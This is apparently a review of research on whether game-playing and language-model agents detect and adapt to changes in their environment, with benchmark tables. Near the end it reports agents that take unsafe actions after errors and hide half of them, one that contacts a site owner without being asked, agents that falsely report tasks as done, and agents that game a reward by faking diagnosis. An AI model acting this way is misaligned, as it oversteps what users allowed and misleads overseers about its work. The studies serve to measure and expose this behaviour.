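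The table summarises how HYDRA performed after various changes.

| Domain | Change | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole++ | The cart becomes 10 times heavier | Reward falls to about 40% of the maximum | About 100% in as few as 6 episodes |
| CartPole++ | Pushes become 2 or 4 times stronger | Reward falls by 80–90% | Full, within a few episodes |
| CartPole++ | The pole becomes 3 or 4 times longer | Reward falls | Substantial |
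| CartPole++ | Gravity rises from 9.8 to 20 or 40 | Little effect | Little or no repair needed |
| CartPole++ | Gravity rises to 80 | The cart becomes uncontrollable | None |
| Science Birds | Gravity increases | Birds fall short of their targets | By episode 28, after a change at episode 7 |
| Science Birds | Hitting the first pig makes a platform collapse and block the second | The agent stops winning | About half of levels |
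| PogoStick | Trees yield 2, 3 or 5 times as many logs | A shorter plan becomes possible | Score rises from about 10,000 to 15,000 |

Mohan and colleagues also tested a deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learning agent that estimates the value of each action. The heavier cart cut its reward to about 20% of the maximum. A version that kept learning had reached only about 40% after 300 episodes, whereas HYDRA recovered fully after about six.

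HYDRA was so fast because it had to correct only one number. In one repair, it added 9 to the cart's assumed mass of 1, giving the correct value of 10. But its designers had given it a list of adjustable quantities, which included the cart's mass, in steps of 1. The DQN had no such list. The comparison shows how much this knowledge helps when the designers allowed for the change, but not how well HYDRA would perform after a change outside the list.

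The stronger pushes did far more harm here than in Boult and colleagues' CartPole experiment, where moderate changes in force made no difference. The agent in that experiment looked at the pole before choosing each push. HYDRA can plan all 200 steps of an episode in advance, so small errors in its predictions probably built up.

### People and programs in Angry Birds

In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) compared people with 11 agents in a version of Angry Birds. They designed one change for each of the eight SAIL-ON types and applied each one to five kinds of physical problem, such as rolling an object into a pig or making something fall on it. They designed the tasks so that the old solution would no longer work. They point out that this should make detection trivial, since a player only has to notice that the usual shot now fails.

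The 47 human participants, who were not experienced players, correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, usually in the first changed task. The best detector among the agents was Datalab, a program with hand-written strategies that had entered an Angry Birds competition. It detected only about 45% of the changes, with an average delay of about eight tasks.

The last three columns of the table show the share of tasks passed in the second half of the changed series. Both DQN agents learned by reinforcement, but one had a component for adapting to novelty while the other kept its policy fixed.

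| Change | People: detected | Datalab: detected | People: passed | Adaptive DQN: passed | Fixed DQN: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 100% | 65% | 95% | 79% | 65% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 95% | 49% | 85% | 73% | 6% |
| A rising air current becomes stronger | 90% | 44% | 78% | 56% | 7% |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 95% | 42% | 69% | 75% | 10% |
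| The slingshot moves to the other side | 100% | 27% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravity turns upside down | 96% | 44% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| The air current pushes down instead of up | 92% | 43% | 78% | 45% | 7% |
| A storm follows the first bird | 97% | 46% | 76% | 21% | 27% |

People passed more than 90% of tasks with the moved slingshot and with inverted gravity, but the learning agents passed almost none. Those agents aimed with a trajectory planner, supplied by the researchers, that assumed the slingshot's usual position and normal gravity. The agents could learn to choose different targets but could not correct the planner. An agent that shot at random passed 3% of tasks under inverted gravity, slightly more than the other agents, presumably because it did not use the planner.

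An agent that plays poorly can also be poor at detecting change if it relies on its own results to do so. Datalab and the other programs with hand-written strategies looked for unusual shifts in their pass rates. One of them, Pig Shooter, fires straight at the pigs whatever the task requires, so its results were usually the same before and after a change, and it detected about 15% of the changes.

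The comparison somewhat favours people on detection, because they had one to four ordinary tasks before the change, while the agents had up to 40. A player with a 2% chance of a false alarm on each task has a 92% chance of avoiding one over four ordinary tasks, but only a 45% chance over 40. The comparison favours the agents on adaptation, because the researchers told the learning agents when the change came and gave them 40 changed tasks, whereas people had four and no warning. The adaptive DQN's higher pass rate with magnetic objects came only with this extra practice.

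### The best detector recovered worst

Goel and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how detection relates to performance. Their agent plays Polycraft, a Minecraft-based game in which players collect materials and craft a pogo stick. Evaluators tested it on 288 changes, running three trials of 50 games for each. The first 5 to 20 games of each trial contained no change. The developers knew 216 of the changes while building the agent, and the overall averages include both the known and the hidden ones.

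The basic version reasons and plans with explicit rules. The researchers also tried adding a model of how the other characters normally behave, which helps detect changes, and a reinforcement learner that takes over when the other recovery methods fail.

| Version | Correctly detected | Trials with false alarms | Delay in games | NRP | Changed games completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 83.3% | 3.2% | 0.69 | 73.5% | 64.4% |
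| With behaviour model | 86.1% | 6.1% | 0.58 | 72.4% | 64.0% |
| With learner | 84.7% | 2.3% | 0.76 | 74.2% | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 0.39 | 68.1% | 61.9% |

The version with both additions was the best detector by every measure, but it completed the fewest games. Goel and colleagues think the two additions interfered with each other. When the learner explores, it changes its surroundings, and the other characters may behave differently in response. The behaviour model then reports the changed behaviour as a novelty, and the agent leaves its task to investigate. The researchers ran each version only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

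The basic agent's results by type of change also show that detecting a change is separate from completing the game. The agent detected 61% of changes in how other characters act but completed 94% of the games with those changes. For changes in relations, such as traders appearing in new places, it detected 96% but completed only 48% of the games.

Two cases help explain this. In one, a rival character starts mining all the diamonds early. The basic agent never noticed the change, but it did fairly well because its planner happened to mine diamonds first. In the other, the agent has to break a device called a tree tap to get rubber from it. The agent noticed that the usual method had failed, but its search for alternatives did not include breaking the tap, so it normally gave up. It succeeded only when the rival happened to chop down the tree at the right moment, which led the agent to break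 the tap for another reason.

### Does an agent need to detect a change?

Holder and colleagues conclude from the whole programme that performance after a change does not depend directly on accurate detection. They add that an agent has to divide its resources between detecting a change and accommodating it. In *NovPhy*, when the air current became stronger and the task needed only a direct hit, human players adapted equally well whether or not they had noticed the change, probably because they only had to adjust their aim slightly. In a few of the other tasks, among players who noticed the change, those who took longer to notice it adapted less well.

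An agent can keep performing its task without detecting every novelty. It may use a method that the change does not affect, or it may keep adjusting its behaviour without determining why the old behaviour failed. Musliner and colleagues note that some randomness in an agent's actions would be enough to get it past certain obstacles.

However, these scores capture only some of the benefits of detecting change. In Polycraft, an agent that fails to make the pogo stick gets zero for that game, whether it stopped safely or kept trying until time ran out. Suppose instead that a success scores 1, a failure scores −5, and stopping to call for help scores 0. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time averages 0.4 per attempt, so it should continue. If a change reduces its success rate to 40%, it averages −2.6 per attempt and should stop. An agent that did not detect this drop would continue and lose points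 on average, yet it would score higher on the SAIL-ON measures than one that stopped.

Under the strongest gravity, HYDRA kept searching for a repair when stopping would have been better, because no repair could make the cart controllable. It had already detected a mismatch, so a designer could have programmed it to stop after several failed repairs and report that it could no longer do the task.

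Asking for help can also prevent a bad solution. In one Polycraft change, a new kind of birch tree yields no rubber. The agent with the learner discovered that destroying all the birches would force its planner to use oaks. This counts as a successful accommodation in the game, but the owner of a real forest would want the agent to ask before destroying any trees.

Detecting change matters most when the agent's output is the product. Holder and colleagues observe that an agent in an interactive task gets feedback as it acts, whereas an image classifier has to ask for it, for example by requesting labels. A game-playing agent may learn from its losses even if it never identifies a change. A program that counts insects in stream samples could assign unfamiliar species to familiar classes for years, and nothing in its results would reveal the error. Unless it can recognise unfamiliar specimens,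 it has no basis for warning the people who use its counts.

### Characterisation and difficulty

Characterisation did not significantly help SAIL-ON agents to adapt, which seems to conflict with HYDRA's quick recovery, since that depended on finding the cart's new mass. The two kinds of characterisation may differ. In the programme's final phase, agents had to describe changes using the eight SAIL-ON types, and a type such as "interaction" does not identify which number in an agent's model to correct. Some agents also recovered with no diagnosis at all. When the collapsing platform blocked HYDRA's second shot, for example, HYDRA moved the first task on its list to the end, and so shot the pigs in the opposite order.

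The programme also found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that the teams labelled novelties as easy, medium or hard and hoped eventually to predict how difficult each would be to detect, characterise and accommodate. In PogoStick, for example, a fivefold increase in logs was labelled easy and a twofold increase hard, but HYDRA updated its model after one episode in both cases. Holder and colleagues say that difficulty depends heavily on the agent, so we cannot conclude from 88.7% in Polycraft and 45% in Angry Birds that one agent is the better detector.

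### What the trials leave out

A standard trial contains one change, which occurs between episodes and then persists. Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know there will be only one. A deployed agent has no such guarantee, and it will usually spend much more of its time in unchanged conditions. Goel and colleagues' evaluation had 864 trials with a change and only three without, so it offered little evidence about how often the agent would raise false alarms during long periods of normal operation.

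Mohan and colleagues focus on single changes because, they say, single faults are by far the most probable in real systems. They exclude faults that cause further faults. But the San Francisco power cut disabled both traffic lights and mobile networks. Two changes can also mask each other. If the cart became ten times heavier and the pushes ten times stronger, the effects would almost cancel out, and HYDRA might not detect a problem until one of them changed back. Even if it did, the faster version of its repair method adjusts only one quantity per repair.

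Gradual change raises a different problem because the detection delay has no single starting point. If a motor loses 1% of its power each week, an alarm in the tenth week could be late or early, depending on how much loss the evaluators consider important.

A change in the middle of an episode would be difficult for any agent that treats the episode as a unit. HYDRA, for example, looks for one set of values that explains everything it observed in an episode. If the cart became heavier halfway through, the best-fitting mass would probably lie between the old value and the new one, and HYDRA would start the next episode with the wrong mass.

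## Do language-model agents notice when their environment changes?

HYDRA could detect a heavier cart because it had predicted where the cart would go. A language-model agent usually has no such prediction to check. It writes a command, reads the computer's output and writes the next command. Its expectations about computers come from training and have no separate, readable form. When it saves a file in a folder, it acts as if the folder is writable, but nobody can look up that assumption or its probability. A monitor therefore has no prediction error to measure.

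Unlike the policy network at the locked door, a language-model agent reads the record of its attempt so far, including any error messages. A failure therefore changes its input, and the agent can respond differently without retraining. Many agents also write some reasoning before each command, and researchers use both the reasoning and the commands to judge whether an agent noticed a change.

### How AGNI breaks an assumption

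The researchers in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, the study of terminal agents, generated their strategy-breaking changes with an automated pipeline called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), in which the language model GPT-5.5 fills every role. In one task, an agent has to start a server in the background, train a small statistical model and register the model with the server. AGNI processes a task like this in five steps:

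1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists what they relied on. Here they relied on nohup, a standard command that keeps a program running in the background.
3. It proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions. They can affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it may do or how the environment responds. Here it proposes a substitute nohup that refuses to launch the server.
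4. It builds the changed environment and writes an adapted solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the adapted solution passes the task's tests and the original solution fails them.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times, without any notice of the change. At least one attempt must succeed, every successful attempt must show that the agent dealt with the change, and no attempt may involve cheating.

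The instructions and tests stay the same throughout. In two runs of the server task, the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini received the message "Operation not permitted". In one run it read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle, started the server without it and passed. In the other it kept using nohup and never got a server running.

The final collection has 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three benchmarks: 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models attempted each version five times. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts before and after the change.

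| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
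| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on every benchmark after the environment changed, but skill at the ordinary tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change but scored more than 12 points below both after it. GPT-OSS-120B likewise beat Grok-4.20 before the change but scored below it afterward.

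The adaptation gap, the difference between the two success rates, can make a weak model look better than it is, because a model with a low original success rate has fewer points to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost about 14 points and GPT-5.4-mini lost 29, but Mistral-Large-3 kept only a third of its original success rate, while GPT-5.4-mini kept about three-fifths.

More reasoning helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and scored about four percentage points lower at high effort.

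### The changes were not a random sample

AGNI discarded every change that left the original solution working, so these drops do not measure how often agents would fail after a random change. On Endless Terminals, the average model lost a little over a third of its successes when a change broke the original solution. If, for example, one software update in 50 broke an agent's usual method, the same drop would average out to a loss of less than 1% over all 50 updates.

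The selection also removed some of the hardest cases, because a change was kept only if GPT-5.5 overcame it at least once in eight attempts. This favours GPT-5.5 in the comparison, but the changes also target its own habits, which could put it at a disadvantage. The changes were relevant to the other models too, since each model used the altered tool or file in more than 90% of its attempts at the changed tasks.

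The researchers asked GPT-5.5 to rate from 1 to 5 how plausibly each change could arise in practice, and it gave 72% of them a 4 or a 5. These ratings are some evidence that the changes were realistic, but they are weaker evidence because GPT-5.5 had also invented the changes.

### Recognising a change and responding to it

The researchers also ran the changed Endless Terminals tasks with an extra sentence in the instructions that stated exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it. This recovered an average of 71.7% of the adaptation gap, with individual models ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. At the average rate, a model that had fallen from 90% to 60% would return to about 82%.

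The extra sentence not only alerts the agent to the change but also gives it the diagnosis before it has committed to a plan. We therefore can't conclude that the agents had failed mostly because they didn't notice the change.

To separate these effects, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on changed tasks. An agent recognised a change if it treated the evidence as unexpected, diagnosed it if it identified the changed condition well enough to guide a response, and revised its strategy if a new method got past the obstacle. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

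In 40.7% of its runs, Grok-4.20 repeated an approach that had already failed, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such repeat, Grok-4.20's next step was another repeat 45% of the time. Mistral-Large-3 had a different weakness, ending 31% of its runs immediately after a step that had failed or only partly worked.

Agents seem to complete far more tasks when they diagnose the change correctly. GPT-5.5 completed 96% of tasks when it revised its strategy after diagnosing the change, compared with 68% when it got past the obstacle without a diagnosis. For Mistral-Large-3, the figures were 57% and 16%. Some of this difference may arise because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to overcome. Still, the results suggest that finding the particular setting or file at fault is more useful than naming the type of change, which is what the SAIL-ON agents had to do.

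The recognition rates come without a false alarm rate because the labels cover only the changed tasks. This matters less here than in a trial of detectors, since the agent also had to finish the task.

### Changes that produce no error message

An agent can see that its plan has failed when a command is refused, but some changes produce no error. In another AGNI task, the agent counts the log lines that contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The changed environment stores the logs in a different text encoding, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing and reports no problem. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini doubted the result, inspected the raw bytes and produced the right counts. In another, GPT-5.5 also found the zero counts suspicious, but it repeated the same kind of search and reported that the words never appeared.

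Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, measured how much an error message helps agents recover from a tool failure. They gave nine models tasks that required a chain of tools and made one tool fail. Explicit failures returned an error code, while silent ones returned a well-formed but wrong answer, such as a negative number of items in stock. When the instructions warned that tools might fail, agents recovered from about 81% of temporary explicit failures but only about 28% of temporary silent ones. For permanent failures, the rates were 38% for explicit and 18% for silent. Only the permanent failures resemble novelty, because an agent can overcome a temporary one by retrying.

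The wording of the message matters too. *LH-Bench* (2026) covers 590 errors that three coding agents met while turning designs into web pages. The agents corrected more than 85% of the errors with structured, compiler-style messages, but only 17% of those signalled by ambiguous configuration problems.

Silent changes are especially dangerous to an agent that remembers how a tool used to work. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with small calendar, task-list and mail services. The environment changes after the agent has worked in it, whereas AGNI's changes are in place before the agent starts. For example, the agent schedules an event and puts the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests". When the agent schedules another event using the old field name, the service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and stores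 an event with no participants.

The agent could have avoided this mistake by reading the tool's current definition, which listed the new name. In such tests, six models with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time, although models with no experience nearly always succeeded. In a harder version, the documentation left out part of what the agent needed. For example, it might list priorities from 1 to 4 without indicating which end is the highest. Agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of runs, agents with valid experience in 100%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%.

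Xu and colleagues found that experience stopped the agents from checking. When only the documentation gave the field names, agents without experience always searched it before first using the tool. Agents with experience did so in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. One wrote, "I could search docs again, but I already know the format". Where complete documentation was available, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with the agent reporting that the task was done.

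Telling these agents that the tool had been updated barely helped. Disclosure helped much more in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, probably because it stated the exact change, so the agent had nothing left to look up. An agent told only that there was an update still has to decide to check what changed, and experienced agents rarely did. They succeeded when they checked the stored result after each request, but this more than doubled the number of language-model calls.

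### Agents that ignore what they find

An agent can also ignore a change that would make its task easier. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the environments of three existing benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. Agents came across it in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%.

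The gap was widest on AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs through simulated apps. The researchers added a command documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". GPT-OSS-120B read this description in 97.5% of runs but used the command in 0.5%.

The researchers had another language model read the runs in which an agent saw the solution but didn't use it, to check whether the agent had rejected it as a possible trap. It found no such cases, and in most of these runs the agent's reasoning never mentioned the solution. When the researchers put the solution in the instructions instead, agents used it and completed many more tasks, much as the terminal agents did better when given a description of the change.

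With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs, up from 11%. On a software benchmark, agents given a file-editing tool completed more tasks but were less likely to use the solutions they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with a dedicated tool applies it straight away instead of examining its surroundings.

Both this study and *When Successful Strategies Fail* found that agents often fail to use the evidence they need even when they receive it. The two differ on how often agents recognise that something is unusual, probably because AGNI's changes block the agent's usual method. An unexpected file leaves that method working, so the agent has no failure to explain. The grid agent likewise had no failure to explain when the lava on its usual detour became harmless.

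### Tests of newer models

GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in the AGNI tests, and developers have since released newer ones. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a task whose hidden rule changes partway through. The agent handles a series of cases in a field such as finance or healthcare. For each case it chooses among four actions of increasing strength, and the rule determines which is best. The agent can also invent cases and see how each action would score. Then, without notice, a new factor replaces one of those in the rule, and another starts to count in the opposite direction.

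The researchers scored performance so that random choices earned 0 and perfect choices earned 100. They also asked each agent to describe the rule before and after the change, and scored how well the differences between its two descriptions matched the real change.

| Model | Performance | Identifying what changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53 | 45 |
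| GPT-6 Luna | 35 | 10 |

The average score was 6.2 points higher when the rule stayed fixed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, but GPT-6 Sol gained almost nothing, so the change had hardly hurt its score even though its description of the change was far from complete. The SAIL-ON trials showed a similar separation between detection and performance. The weakest models also gained less than a point, but they had never learned the original rule, so changing it could not lower their scores much.

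Newer models do very well when a fault is obvious and the task is narrow. In *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), agents read some files, created an issue in the software-management system GitLab and wrote a report, using wording supplied in the instructions. The faults included rate limits, refused requests and responses that got lost on the way back. In one set of tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case without advice. Most of these faults were temporary, so the result is better evidence of persistence than of noticing a lasting change.

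Gupta also found that advice about recovery can do harm. In a separate experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, some agents received a list of unfinished steps with guidance, and others received a neutral reminder to take one more turn. Among 215 matched pairs of runs, there were 17 in which only the agent with the neutral reminder succeeded and none in which only the agent with the advice did. With the older GPT-4o mini, every agent that did worse with the advice gave up after a rate limit, even though it still had tools available. The advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked, which may have encouraged the agents to stop too soon.

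### Training agents to adapt

Ordinary training can improve an agent's skills without teaching it to cope with change. The AGNI researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 unchanged terminal tasks using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on ordinary Endless Terminals tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. The adaptation gap grew from 29 to 46 percentage points.

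A second method, ECHO, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will display. It raised success to 68.7% on ordinary tasks and 26.3% on changed ones. The gap was still 42 points, but the success rate on changed tasks was now 38% of the rate on ordinary ones, compared with about 20% both before training and after GRPO. This may be because learning to predict the terminal's output helps the model recognize unusual output, though the study didn't test that explanation.

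GRPO training helped more when it included changed environments than when it used ordinary tasks alone. The researchers replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions made by AGNI and trained with GRPO again. Success on new changed tasks rose from 11.1% to 27.6%, and reached 29.5% when the training set contained both the original and the changed version of each task, so that the model could learn from the contrast. Performance on ordinary tasks barely fell. On TB-Lite, which was harder for this model, success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

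The researchers then made the agent label the purpose of each command as execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Adding this requirement to the instructions of the model trained on paired tasks raised its success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. A model trained with the requirement from the start succeeded on 37.9% of them.

Rewarding the labels directly worked less well. One version of the training gave extra reward for trying new fixes after a failed command and a "diagnose" or "revise" label. Agents learned to use these labels soon after 88% of failures, up from 32%, but success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%, and the share of commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%. The agents apparently learned to act as if they were diagnosing problems without getting better at solving them.

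Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, found a similar weakness in agents trained on a fixed set of tools. They trained a small model until it was almost perfect in an unchanged environment, then altered the names, formats and rules of the tools. For example, a tool that used to multiply a number by 0.5 now multiplied it by 0.1, as its new description stated. Agents trained by imitation and agents trained by reinforcement learning both got worse. Adding unusual tool responses and altered names to the training examples made the agents trained by imitation more robust.

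Both studies tested their remedies on changes similar to those used in training. AGNI produced both the training and the test changes, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the kinds of change AGNI tends to make.

### Giving the agent something to check

Another approach is to give a language-model agent explicit assumptions, like a planner's, that it can check against the world. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) does this for an agent's memory. Each note comes with a test that the agent can run on the current environment before relying on the note. For the calendar, a note about the "attendees" field might come with a command that looks up the current field names. When the environment changed silently between sessions, the agent's success rate fell from 80.7% to 70.6%, and the tests rejected all 537 notes that the change had made invalid. An agent without memory,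 which solved each task from scratch, succeeded 68.9% of the time and spent more per success.

*EvoBelief* (2026) applies a similar idea to a grid much like the one with the yellow and blue keys. The blue key opens the door for 20 episodes, and then only the green key does. A language model, Haiku 4.5, writes down rules about how the grid works and runs experiments to test them. It solved most episodes both before and after the switch. Two harder versions add hidden conditions, such as a box that the agent can lift only when the door is shut and its hands are empty. An agent whose world model stayed frozen rarely solved the harder versions. Without experiments, the agent never gathered enough evidence to trust the new rules.

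### When persistence does harm

In the AGNI tests, the models that adapted best (GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on the changed tasks than on the originals, while the weakest models took less than one extra turn. But persistence can also lead an agent to do things its user would not have allowed.

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman et al., 2026) exposed agents to ordinary errors such as missing files, denied permissions and web pages that no longer existed. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (about 65%), the agent did something unsafe that the researchers rated medium or high in severity. Agents told the user about only half of these actions. The errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with unsafe behaviour were longer than the rest.

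In one run, the agent had to fetch a dataset from a website that kept refusing requests because it had received too many. The agent searched the site by other routes, found the owner's CV and email address, and sent the owner an unsolicited message asking for the file. It then searched the owner's GitHub account until its time ran out. The agent had recognised the obstacle and changed its strategy several times, so the run would score well on a measure of adaptation that counted only those two steps.

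AGNI screens out attempts that cheat on the task, but it does not check whether an obstacle was there for a reason. If a folder becomes read-only, the study counts restoring write access as a valid way to adapt. In a company, an administrator might have locked the folder to protect its contents. The error message would be the same in both cases, so the agent would have to ask someone before changing the permissions.
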